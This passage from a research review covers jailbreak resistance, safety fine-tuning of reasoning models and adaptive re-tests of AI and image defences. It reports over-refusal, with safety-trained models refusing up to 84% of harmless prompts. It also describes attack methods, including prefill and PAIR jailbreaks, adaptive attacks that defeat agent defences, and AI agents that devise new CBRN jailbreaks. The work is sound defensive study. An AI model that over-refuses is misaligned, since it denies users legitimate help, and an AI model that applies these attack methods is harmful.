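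### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Anthropic accepts in its statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the remaining ones by monitoring. On this view, a defence that can be broken is still useful, because an attacker who needs many hours may give up, or may trigger enough blocks for the company to notice and close the account. A drawback of monitoring is that Anthropic has to keep customers' data for 30 days.

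Sharma and colleagues also consider long projects. If a dangerous process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this model as an illustration, because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who can retry, or fill the gaps from another source, would do better.

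Independent testing supports the claim that models have become harder to jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. He attributes the gains to investment in safeguards, since a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance. But the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and protection varies with the type of request. Davies reports jailbreak times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

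Nasr and colleagues agree with defenders that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks, but they don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. Hours of expert effort are also a poor measure of how hard a defence is to break once someone has published a working jailbreak or automated the search, because later attackers don't have to repeat the work. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts before a first success from 13 to 46, excluding scenarios where the attack never succeeded. That increase might discourage a person attacking by hand, but it is trivial for an automated attack.

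## Cheaper safety training for reasoning models, 2025 and 2026

Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered chatbots' mathematics and coding scores by a few per cent, but it can halve a reasoning model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues measured the loss on three 32-billion-parameter models, which other teams had made by training the same chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, to reason at length. They used full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and ran five passes over 1,000 safety examples. Their DirectRefusal dataset pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed train of thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning copied from a larger model.

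| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy, before safety training | 58.6% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| after DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 40.4% | 34.8% |
| after SafeChain | 51.5% | 54.5% | 41.4% |
| Harmful answers, before safety training | 60.4% | 50.7% | 29.5% |
| after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| after SafeChain | 30.8% | 42.1% | 30.5% |

Qwen-32B-Instruct scores 40.4% on GPQA, so DirectRefusal erased the entire gain from reasoning training on this test. The SafeChain losses are less certain, because GPQA has only 198 questions and each score has a sampling margin of about 7 points.

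The safety test consisted of 1,000 harmful questions put to each model directly, without jailbreaks. It included no harmless questions, so it could not detect over-refusal. DirectRefusal also draws on BeaverTails, the same collection the test questions came from.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) applied full fine-tuning with DirectRefusal to three smaller DeepSeek models, which also lost reasoning accuracy. Researchers disagree about the cause, and each explanation has its own remedy.

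### Restricting the update

Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that full fine-tuning changes the model in far more ways than refusal requires. Their remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that adds a small trained correction to each large table of parameters W:

new W = W + (α / r) × B × A

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers, while B and A together hold only 8,000 when r = 1.

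In tests on reasoning models, LoRA improved safety about as much as full fine-tuning did and kept accuracy on four reasoning and programming benchmarks close to that of the original models. A rank of 1 was enough. The tests did not include jailbreaks or measure over-refusal.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) later used LoRA to train seven models on DirectRefusal. No model's average reasoning accuracy fell by more than 4.7 points, but the models refused between 8% and 84% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with at most 5% before training. This was not an exact replication, because they applied LoRA to different layers and used a higher rank, but it suggests that LoRA can protect reasoning while leaving much of the safety tax in place.

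### Safety data in the model's own style

Another explanation for the safety tax is that a model trained on another model's answers also learns an unfamiliar way of reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore have the model restate each safety example in its own words before training on it. Their method, DGR, keeps the original text if the new version is too long or comments on the instructions.

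They tested DGR with full fine-tuning on s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training:

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety score, original text | Safety score, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

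Rewriting recovered much of the loss on two datasets but little on STAR-1, and a safety tax of 9 to 16 points remained. The utility scores may be unreliable. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the 57.4% scored by the chat model it was built from. The 5,000-token limit on thinking and answering may have cut s1.1-7B's reasoning short.

Lee and colleagues go further by having the model write its own safety data. ThinkSafe tells the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, then records its reasoning and refusal. It also collects the model's ordinary answers to harmless requests. A filter removes unsafe text, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction.

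Their theoretical argument uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For any source of safe answers r and original model p,

KL(r ‖ p) = −ln a + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

where a is the share of the model's own answers that the filter accepts and p⁺ is the distribution of those accepted answers. If a is 0.9, the first term is about 0.11 for every source. Only the model's own accepted answers make the second term zero. The instruction to refuse shifts the answers to harmful requests somewhat, so ThinkSafe reaches this minimum only on harmless ones. As the paper acknowledges, a small divergence does not guarantee that accuracy will survive.

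In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data from a DeepSeek model of similar size. This supports the explanation that unfamiliar text damages reasoning, but the DeepSeek model was also the weaker reasoner, so its data may have been worse. Other results in the same paper count against the explanation. The text in STAR-1 was much harder for Qwen3-1.7B to predict than its own (perplexity of 7.35 compared with 1.55), yet LoRA training on STAR-1 left its reasoning accuracy at 65.0%, compared with 64.9% before. This suggests that unfamiliar text does little damage when the update is small.

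ThinkSafe used Llama-Guard-3 both to filter the training data and to score the model on the harmful-request tests, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular.

### Correcting the words that decide the answer

In standard fine-tuning, every word of a sample answer counts equally, although the first few usually determine whether the model refuses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this spreads the update over text that has nothing to do with safety. Their method, OPSA, uses two copies of the model. The student writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy with an added safety instruction, gives its own probabilities for each next token in that answer. Training then reduces

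sum over tokens of the KL divergence between teacher and student

Suppose only two next words are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. If the teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the student gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. Later in the answer, both copies may give the same probabilities, in which case the divergence is zero and nothing needs correcting. In a test on 500 harmful requests, the divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30.

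Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe on five models, using full fine-tuning for both. The models trained with OPSA averaged 3.0 points higher on five reasoning and programming tests and gave harmful answers 4.7 points less often. They still scored 0.4 to 5.8 points lower than the original models on mathematics and science.

The tests also included four families of jailbreak. OPSA did best against attacks that supply the opening words of an answer, none of which succeeded on two of the five models. It did less well against PAIR, which revises its request in response to the model's replies. On three of the models, PAIR elicited more of the 159 harmful behaviours after OPSA training than after ThinkSafe training. A fixed collection of human-written jailbreaks elicited between 62% and 100% of the behaviours at least once from models trained with OPSA.

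This approach is slow because the student has to keep writing new answers during training. Lee and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model with a similar method in 37 hours. ThinkSafe took 3 hours, including the time to generate its data.

### Projecting out the conflict

A safety update may also damage reasoning because the two goals pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Orthogonal gradient projection removes that part of the update. In OGPSA, the method Guanglong Sun and colleagues propose in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, the safety gradient g becomes

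g′ = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ

where each uⱼ is a direction of length 1 that matters to a general ability. They estimate these directions from small sets of ordinary examples and update them during training.

In a hypothetical model with two parameters, the gradient of the reasoning loss is (3, 4) and the gradient of the safety loss is (2, −4). A plain safety step subtracts 0.01 times the safety gradient from the parameters, which lowers the safety loss by about 0.01 × (2² + 4²) = 0.20. The same step raises the reasoning loss by about 0.10, because the dot product of the two gradients is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−4) = −10.

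The reasoning gradient has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8), and g · u = 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2. Projection gives

(2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

Now 3 × 3.2 + 4 × (−2.4) = 0, so the step leaves the reasoning loss almost unchanged. The safety loss falls by about 0.16 instead of 0.20.

SAVeR², from Yichen Sun and colleagues, projects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. If the safety gradient were (4, 2), a safety step would also improve reasoning, so SAVeR² would leave the gradient unchanged. OGPSA would still reduce it to (1.6, −1.2), losing four fifths of the safety progress. Both methods protect only the abilities their reference examples cover, and the calculation holds only for small steps.

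The evidence for OGPSA comes from ordinary chat models, not reasoning models. Its main reported result on Qwen2.5-7B is an "average performance gain" of 42.7%, compared with 34.0% for standard two-stage safety training. That figure averages relative changes on ten tests, so tests with low starting scores dominate it. SimpleQA, which rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of difference. A plain average of the six utility tests is clearer. It shows a safety tax of 1.9 points with OGPSA and 5.1 with standard training, at almost the same level of safety.

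### Verifiable rewards

SAVeR² combines projection with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from their scores. A program checks its answers to mathematics problems and runs its code. For harmful requests, the reward is

safety reasoning + absence of harmful content + consistency + usefulness

Consistency here means that the reasoning and the final answer agree. The paper calls all of these rewards verifiable, but another language model, GPT-4o, assigns the safety ones, so they are less objective than a check on a mathematical answer.

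On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, SAVeR² almost eliminated harmful answers and scored 64.8% on five utility tests, down from 65.5% before training. But those safety scores match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless prompts, up from 5% for the original model. Extra training on harmless prompts cut that refusal rate to 22% but also lowered the safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. The paper's comparison of refusal rates doesn't include reasoning scores for the version with extra training, so it doesn't establish that one model had both low over-refusal and intact reasoning.

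Removing projection lowered accuracy modestly, by 2.5 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems and by 1.2 points on a programming test. The programming scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, in which case 1.2 points would be two problems.

Reward training does not always reduce the safety tax. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that SAVeR² also uses. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. Their own method, ESPG, tries random changes to the parameters and favours those that earn higher rewards. It cut unsafe responses to 9.9%, with 92.5% accuracy. The two methods used different amounts of data, and each result comes from one training run, so the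 comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

### The published evidence side by side

This table lists the main claims in a common format. Where a cell has three scores, they are for the original model, the baseline and the new method, in that order. Higher scores are better. Scores in the ThinkSafe row are averages over seven models, and those in the OPSA row are averages over five.

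| Method | Baseline | Safety scores | Utility scores | Utility tests | Over-refusal measured | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGR | DirectRefusal, original text | 38.3, 99.5, 96.3 | 57.8, 18.5, 48.7 | 4 | No | Static |
| ThinkSafe | STAR-1 | 51.2, 64.4, 72.7 | 64.4, 63.5, 65.5 | 4 | Yes | Static |
| OPSA | ThinkSafe | 45.9, 82.8, 87.5 | 68.3, 64.8, 67.9 | 5 | Yes | Static, plus one that responds to the model's replies |
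| OGPSA | Two-stage safety training | 55.8, 88.4, 87.8 | 56.9, 51.8, 55.0 | 6 | Not separately | Static, plus an automated search run on each model |
| SAVeR², 7B | STAR-1 | 51.7, 94.3, 99.0 | 65.5, 61.5, 64.8 | 5 | Yes | Static, including reworded requests |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the models, tests and judges differ. None of these attacks exploited the design of the method being tested. Attacks that did so broke most of the jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested.

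### Earlier methods as later baselines

A paper that proposes a new method usually reruns older ones for comparison, which partially replicates the earlier work. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes SafeChain and STAR-1 as improving safety while preserving reasoning. The table compares such claims with later runs. StrongReject is a set of harmful requests.

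| Earlier result | Later run | Change in reasoning, in points | Harmful answers on StrongReject | Does the result recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal causes a large loss | Xie and colleagues, one model, full fine-tuning | −39.3 | Fell from 62% to 0.3% | Yes |
| DirectRefusal causes a large loss | Lee and colleagues, seven models, LoRA | −4.7 to +1.9 | Fell on six models | No, the loss is much smaller |
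| SafeChain preserves reasoning | Lee and colleagues, seven models, LoRA | −5.1 to +2.6 | Fell on three models, rose on four | On some models |
| SafeChain preserves reasoning | Fu and colleagues, five models, full fine-tuning | −12.7 to +0.2 | Fell on four models, rose on one | On one model |
| STAR-1 preserves reasoning | Lee and colleagues, seven models, LoRA | −3.3 to +2.5 | Fell on all | On most models |
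| STAR-1 preserves reasoning | Yichen Sun and colleagues, three models | −4.7 to −2.5 | Fell on all | No |
| STAR-1 preserves reasoning | Xie and colleagues, one model, full fine-tuning | −17.1 | Fell from 62% to 0.3% | No |
| ThinkSafe nearly preserves reasoning | Fu and colleagues, five models, full fine-tuning | −7.4 to −0.7 | Fell on all | On one model |

The results for SafeChain are the most consistent. When it reduces reasoning ability only slightly, it often adds little safety. Averaged over Lee and colleagues' seven models and three tests, the share of harmful answers rose from 48.8% to 49.5% with SafeChain. *STAR-S* (2026) found that SafeChain raised Qwen3-14B's safety score on jailbreaks only from 20.8 to 23.7, and lowered its score on plain harmful requests. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes the gains from SafeChain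 and STAR-1 as partial and inconsistent.

The results for STAR-1 vary much more, even on the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Yichen Sun and colleagues found that 99% of its answers on StrongReject were safe and that it refused 30% of harmless XSTest prompts. Lee and colleagues, who used LoRA, found that 52% of its answers were safe and that it refused 2.4% of the harmless prompts. LoRA may have produced a weaker version of STAR-1, with less safety and less over-refusal. If so, a paper's training settings can make STAR-1 look unsafe or overcautious.

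Every team that ran these later tests was promoting a rival method, which gave it a reason to tune older methods less carefully. Some teams did try to make the comparison fairer. *Internalizing Safety Understanding*, for example, doubled the number of passes over STAR-1's small dataset.

The re-test of ThinkSafe is more informative because full fine-tuning made the method much safer than in its developers' own tests. It also made the loss in reasoning scores larger. On the three reasoning tests and five models that both teams used, the developers measured changes of −1.0 to +3.5 points, while Fu and colleagues measured losses of 1.6 to 9.3 points. ThinkSafe's average lead over SafeChain on those tests fell from 1.7 points to 0.5, though it remained safer than SafeChain on all five models.

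A wider over-refusal test revealed another drawback of ThinkSafe. Fu and colleagues' version refused at most 5% of harmless XSTest prompts but between 8% and 27% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. SafeChain refused no more than 3% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

On this evidence, the advantages claimed for SafeChain, STAR-1 and ThinkSafe are smaller than first reported. Searches up to December 2026 found no independent re-test of DGR, OPSA, OGPSA, SAVeR² or ESPG. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's LoRA recipe also lacks an independent re-test, because Lee and colleagues used different settings and did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

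## How often the gains survived

Nobody has independently re-tested the newest methods for reasoning models, so any count of outcomes has to rely on older claims. The most useful evidence comes from teams that re-tested several methods at once, because they applied the same rules to each method. The table lists 14 such re-tests.

The outcome is how much of a method's advantage remained. When a team measured only safety, the advantage is the extra protection over an undefended model, and the safety tax remains unmeasured.

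| Field | Re-test | Methods, and how the team chose them | Measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors from seven papers | Safety only | 5 shrank, 5 collapsed |
| | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | All 9 unproven white-box defences at one conference | Safety only | 2 held, 1 shrank, 6 collapsed |
| | Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 from three conferences, each illustrating an idea | Safety only | None held, most collapsed |
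| | Croce and Hein, 2020 | 49 deterministic models whose developers shared models or code | Safety and clean accuracy | Of 18 leads over plain adversarial training, 10 held and 8 collapsed |
| | Croce and colleagues, 2022 | 9 defences that adjust to each image | Safety and speed | 4 shrank, 5 collapsed |
| | Pan and Yao, 2026 | More than 20 training methods | Safety, clean accuracy and speed | No count; one large time saving held |
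| Watermarks | Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025 | 3 text watermarks | Safety only | No count; the best attacks removed 18% to 49% of marks without spoiling the text |
| | Abud and colleagues, 2026 | 32 image watermarks | Safety and image quality | No count; fixed attacks only |
| Unlearning | Łucki and colleagues, 2024 | RMU, with two methods for comparison | Safety and general ability | RMU collapsed on downloadable models |
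| | Fan and colleagues, first released in 2025 | 12 methods from three families | Safety and general ability | No count; RMU had the best balance |
| Fine-tuning safeguards | Qi and colleagues, 2025 | 2 with published models | Safety and general ability | Both broad claims collapsed |
| | Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | 5 defended models and 7 rebuilt methods | Safety and general ability | None withstood the strongest attacks |
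| Chatbots and agents | Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 defences for AI agents | Safety only | Attacks beat all 8 more than half the time |
| | Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12, chosen to cover four approaches | Safety, and usefulness for 7 | 1 shrank, 11 collapsed |

The 11 collapses in the last row include the agent defence MELON, because attackers who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Attackers without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model.

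These outcomes can't be combined into a single survival rate because they measure different things. Athalye and colleagues' six collapses are defences that lost nearly all their robustness. The eight collapses in Croce and Hein's row are models that lost a lead over another defended model, though they often kept some protection. The watermark figures count erased marks and have no comparable threshold for success or failure.

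The five re-tests that measured only safety can refute a claim of a low safety tax but can't confirm one, because a method whose protection holds up may still have a higher tax than its developers reported.

### A recount against a common baseline

Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 figures can be used to count how many claimed tax reductions survived, though they did not make this count themselves. They re-tested 27 models besides the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, at a limit of about 8 brightness levels per pixel. For 18 of the 27, the developers had reported higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, ten of these 18 kept at least 83% of their reported lead, and the other eight fell below plain adversarial training.

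A more robust model reduces the safety tax only if it doesn't give up more clean accuracy. Eight of the 18 models had at least the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training, and of those eight apparent reductions, three held and five collapsed. Allowing a shortfall of just 0.2 points in clean accuracy adds two more models that held, which raises the survival rate from 38% to 50% (five of ten).

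The choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of attack. One of the 18 models is plain adversarial training, stopped early, with 53.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Only three of the other 17 beat it, and all three used training images from outside CIFAR-10. The stronger attack had eliminated eight leads, and the better baseline eliminates another six. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the early-stopped model has a larger network than at least one of the others, TRADES.

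### What a small count can bear

Nasr and colleagues found no robust defence among 12. Suppose that a share p of all such defences would survive a test like theirs, and that the 12 were a random sample. The chance that none of them survives is then

(1 − p)¹²

If p is 22.1%, this chance is 5%. A higher survival rate would make the result less likely still, so 22.1% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. In general, for n failures out of n,

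upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Two failures out of two, as in Qi and colleagues' re-test, put the upper limit on the true survival rate at 78%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row. If the 18 leads in the recount were a random sample, the ten that survived would be compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 78%.

The formula also assumes that the defences fail independently. Three of the 12 are filters built in the same way, with small differences in size and training data, so an attack that beats one is likely to beat the others. If defences that use the same approach always failed together, the 12 would count as only four independent cases, and the limit would rise to 53%.

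The larger problem is that neither the 12 nor Tramèr and colleagues' 13 were chosen at random. If Tramèr and colleagues expected two defences to fail in the same way, they included only one. Reporting the whole list rules out one kind of bias, but a list designed to teach different lessons isn't a representative sample of the field.

The way testers choose defences can greatly affect the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose 22 of 100 defences are sound. A random sample of 12 would contain no sound defence only about 5% of the time. But if testers look for suspicious results, they might be five times as likely to pick any given flawed defence as any given sound one. About 5% of their picks would then be sound, and all 12 would be flawed about 52% of the time.

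Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because testers favour methods that passed peer review and have public code, and these may be sounder than average. All 13 defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study had code that was public or available on request, so the study excluded methods whose developers would not share it.

Failed attacks are also harder to publish than successful ones, because a failed attack proves little. If teams drop the defences they can't break, published studies will overstate how often defences fail. Nobody knows how often this happens, because dropped attempts go unreported.

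### From 1,652 papers to 46

A survival rate also needs a denominator, the number of claims that somebody could have tested. The best estimate is for image defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, wanted to find out whether language models could break such defences by themselves, and began by collecting as many defences as they could. They searched nearly all of 612,495 papers that researchers had posted online over ten years, and narrowed them down in stages:

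| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Possibly about adversarial examples | Just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about a defence | 1,652 |
| Clearly a defence, with public code, and different from the others | 211 |
| Code that the team could run | 46 |

The figure of 1,652 defences is too high because it includes many false matches; the team set its filter to admit doubtful papers rather than miss real ones. The figure of 211 is too low because it leaves out defences without public code and most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, which are trained differently, though one would attack them all in the same way.

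Even the smaller figure, 211, is large compared with the number of re-tests. Carlini and colleagues count just over thirty published image defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. That would be about one in seven of the 211 if all were among them. AutoAttack and RobustBench have covered many more models, but mainly with a standard attack.

At the last stage, 165 of the 211 papers dropped out. Carlini and colleagues gave up on most of them after a few hours, usually because the code needed outdated software or came without adequate instructions. They say explicitly that they are not accusing these papers of error, and a defence may work well even if its code no longer runs. But re-testing it then takes much more work, so the claim is likely to stay untested.

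Newer papers come with more material. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checked what developers had released with 687 methods papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 33% came with code, data and trained weights, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% had no code. The papers cover all of machine learning, so the shares for safety methods may differ. Without the original weights, a team re-testing a method has to train its own copy, and can't be sure that a failure isn't due to its own training.

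### Which causes anyone looked for

Most of the recorded failures come from weak attacks. The 14 re-tests can't show that weak attacks are the most common fault, however, because they looked for the three possible faults at very different rates:

| Fault in the original evaluation | Re-tests that looked for it | Example of what they found |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 14 of 14 | Attack success on MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96% |
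| Narrow test of usefulness | 5 of 14 | TAR's loss was 11 points on multiple-choice questions and 70 on school mathematics |
| Poorly tuned baseline | 1 of 14 | Weight averaging turned a fast method's 5.6-point lead over PGD training into a small deficit |

Abud, Fan, Qi, Hossain and Nasr, each with colleagues, ran the five checks that assessed usefulness in a new way. These checks did not always find a hidden loss of usefulness. RMU did well in Fan and colleagues' broader tests, and Gaussian Shading's claim to leave image quality unchanged also held. Hidden losses are therefore not inevitable, but five checks are too few to show how often they occur.

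Only Pan and Yao gave the baseline the same training as the newer methods. Many of the other teams compared a defence with an undefended model, which needs no tuning, so a badly tuned baseline could not have misled them. This problem arises when developers compare a new method with an older one, as they do in claims about reasoning models. The advantages of SafeChain, STAR-1 and ThinkSafe shrank in later comparisons, but rival developers ran all of those.

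A method can also have more than one fault. Once a team has broken a defence, it has little reason to measure how much the defence degrades performance or to retune the baselines. The claim's failure is then attributed to the weak attack in the original evaluation, and the other faults are never found.

### Who re-tests, and what they gain

Nicholas Carlini or Francesco Croce is an author of seven of the 14 re-tests. Their experience makes the attacks stronger, but the interests of a few people largely determine which methods get tested.

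According to Carlini and colleagues, academics don't usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break around ten at a time. This explains why the record of re-tests consists of a few large batches, and why a method unlike any other may go untested for a long time.

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem across machine learning. The largest conferences generally have no official way to attach a correction to a published paper and can't force anyone to withdraw one. In one case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because the new algorithm's developers had tuned the standard one badly. He reported this on social media but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field would not value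 it. In another case, a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples received 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because little formal evidence exists.

One of their examples is a paper that claimed to reduce the tax. The paper, presented at the ICML conference in 2022, proposed condensing a dataset into a few artificial samples and claimed that a model trained on them would be both accurate and private. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and did worse than a standard method. The paper had passed review and won an award at the conference before anyone published that comparison.

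Developers have several reasons to keep using weak attacks. A fixed set of known attacks is quick to run, and reviewers accept it because other papers use the same set. Strong attacks on language models are slow and need careful tuning. One widely used automated attack runs for 500 steps and queries the model 512 times at each, a total of 256,000 queries to optimise a single text. Nasr and colleagues consider current testing of language-model defences worse than testing of image defences was a decade ago, because developers who do run automated attacks rarely adapt them to the defence.

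A weak attack also makes a result look better, and reviewers are unlikely to notice. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and reviewers have only weeks to assess them. Schaeffer and colleagues say that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. A developer who spends months on a stronger attack may have nothing to publish. Developers who honestly believe in their method can stop testing once convention allows.

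### Re-testing by AI agents

If AI agents could re-test defences cheaply, they could test much of the backlog. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that stays within the permitted limit. The agent succeeds if its attack cuts the classifier's accuracy by more than half. The benchmark has 51 implementations from the 46 papers, and 24 simplified versions of known defences written as exercises.

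In March 2025, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations, or 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the exercises, breaking 75%, but broke only 13% of the real implementations. By the time the paper appeared at a conference in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had raised the best result for a single agent on real code to 30%, using Claude Opus 4, and an ensemble of agents broke 37%.

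The March results show where the agents got stuck:

| Step | Implementations on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in a usable form | 31 of 51 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. No model broke any of the 16 implementations written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. The agents also failed at work that required insight. They never found the right way around a defence's obfuscated gradients, although researchers had published the techniques in 2018, and giving them an existing attack paper did not help much.

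An agent's failure to break a defence is no evidence that the defence is sound. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so a break in the benchmark does not settle the original claim either. The threshold for a break is also crude, since a classifier that falls from 90% to 46% accuracy would count as unbroken even if its developers had claimed 70%.

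Searches up to December 2026 found no newer score on this benchmark, and the 2025 figures surely understate what current models can do. *Claudini* (2026) gives some idea of the improvement. It gave coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex more than 30 earlier attack methods, a program for scoring attacks and a fixed computing budget, and let them devise new ones. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model for detecting unsafe content, the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The agents' methods also worked against a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign.

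These agents improved on the human-designed attacks they started from, which the 2025 agents could not do even when given the answer. The task was easier in one respect, because the researchers had already set up the target and the scoring, whereas an agent in *AutoAdvExBench* first has to get someone else's old code working.

Salunkhe and colleagues asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers, chosen to fit a limited computing budget. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and weights were available. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code. A long-running human effort that did not use the original code reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%), though without the same limits on computing.

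The unsuccessful attempts used on average only 29% of their computing allowance, so most did not fail for lack of resources. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents was among the strongest models of late 2026, so these rates are probably lower than the best now achievable. The rates also measure only whether a published number can be reproduced. RepNoise and TAR would have passed that test, because Qi and colleagues' new results included the published figures.

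The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a team could afford to attack every defence that has working code and report all the outcomes. Testers could then cover more defences, and would no longer need to pick the ones likely to give a publishable result.

### Model inversion as a comparison

Privacy research provides a check from outside the fields in the table. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face-recognition model reconstructs recognisable faces of the people in its training data. Earlier in 2026, Rasmus Torp and colleagues published a study of three defences against this attack, which found that the more private models were also less robust to adversarial examples. A model's accuracy with and without adversarial examples predicted its leakage almost perfectly. Several newer defences seemed to provide privacy without a matching loss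 of robustness.

In October 2026, Smith, Torp and Breuer re-tested these exceptions in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. The usual evaluation runs one attack with fixed settings, even on defences that interfere with the gradients the attack follows. Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss and made its steps ten times larger. On the FaceScrub face dataset, leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59.

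The table shows the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person. The adapted figure is the highest share across the original attack and two new versions. The last two columns show the undefended model's leakage minus each defence's leakage under the same conditions.

| Model | Standard attack | Adapted attack | Advantage, standard attack | Advantage, adapted attack |
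|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | – | – |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 71.8 points | 27.7 points |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 43.2 | 37.9 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 42.2 | 9.6 |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 36.7 | 26.5 |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 6.9 | 9.3 |

All eight defences leaked more under the adapted attack, but so did the undefended model. Re-testing the defences alone would therefore have made all eight look worse. Relative to the undefended model, four defences kept at least 87% of their advantage and the other four kept less. None of the advantages collapsed, although Trap-MID's came close. On a second dataset, CelebA, NegLS's advantage grew because its leakage rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, while the undefended model's rose from 45.9% to 69.5%.

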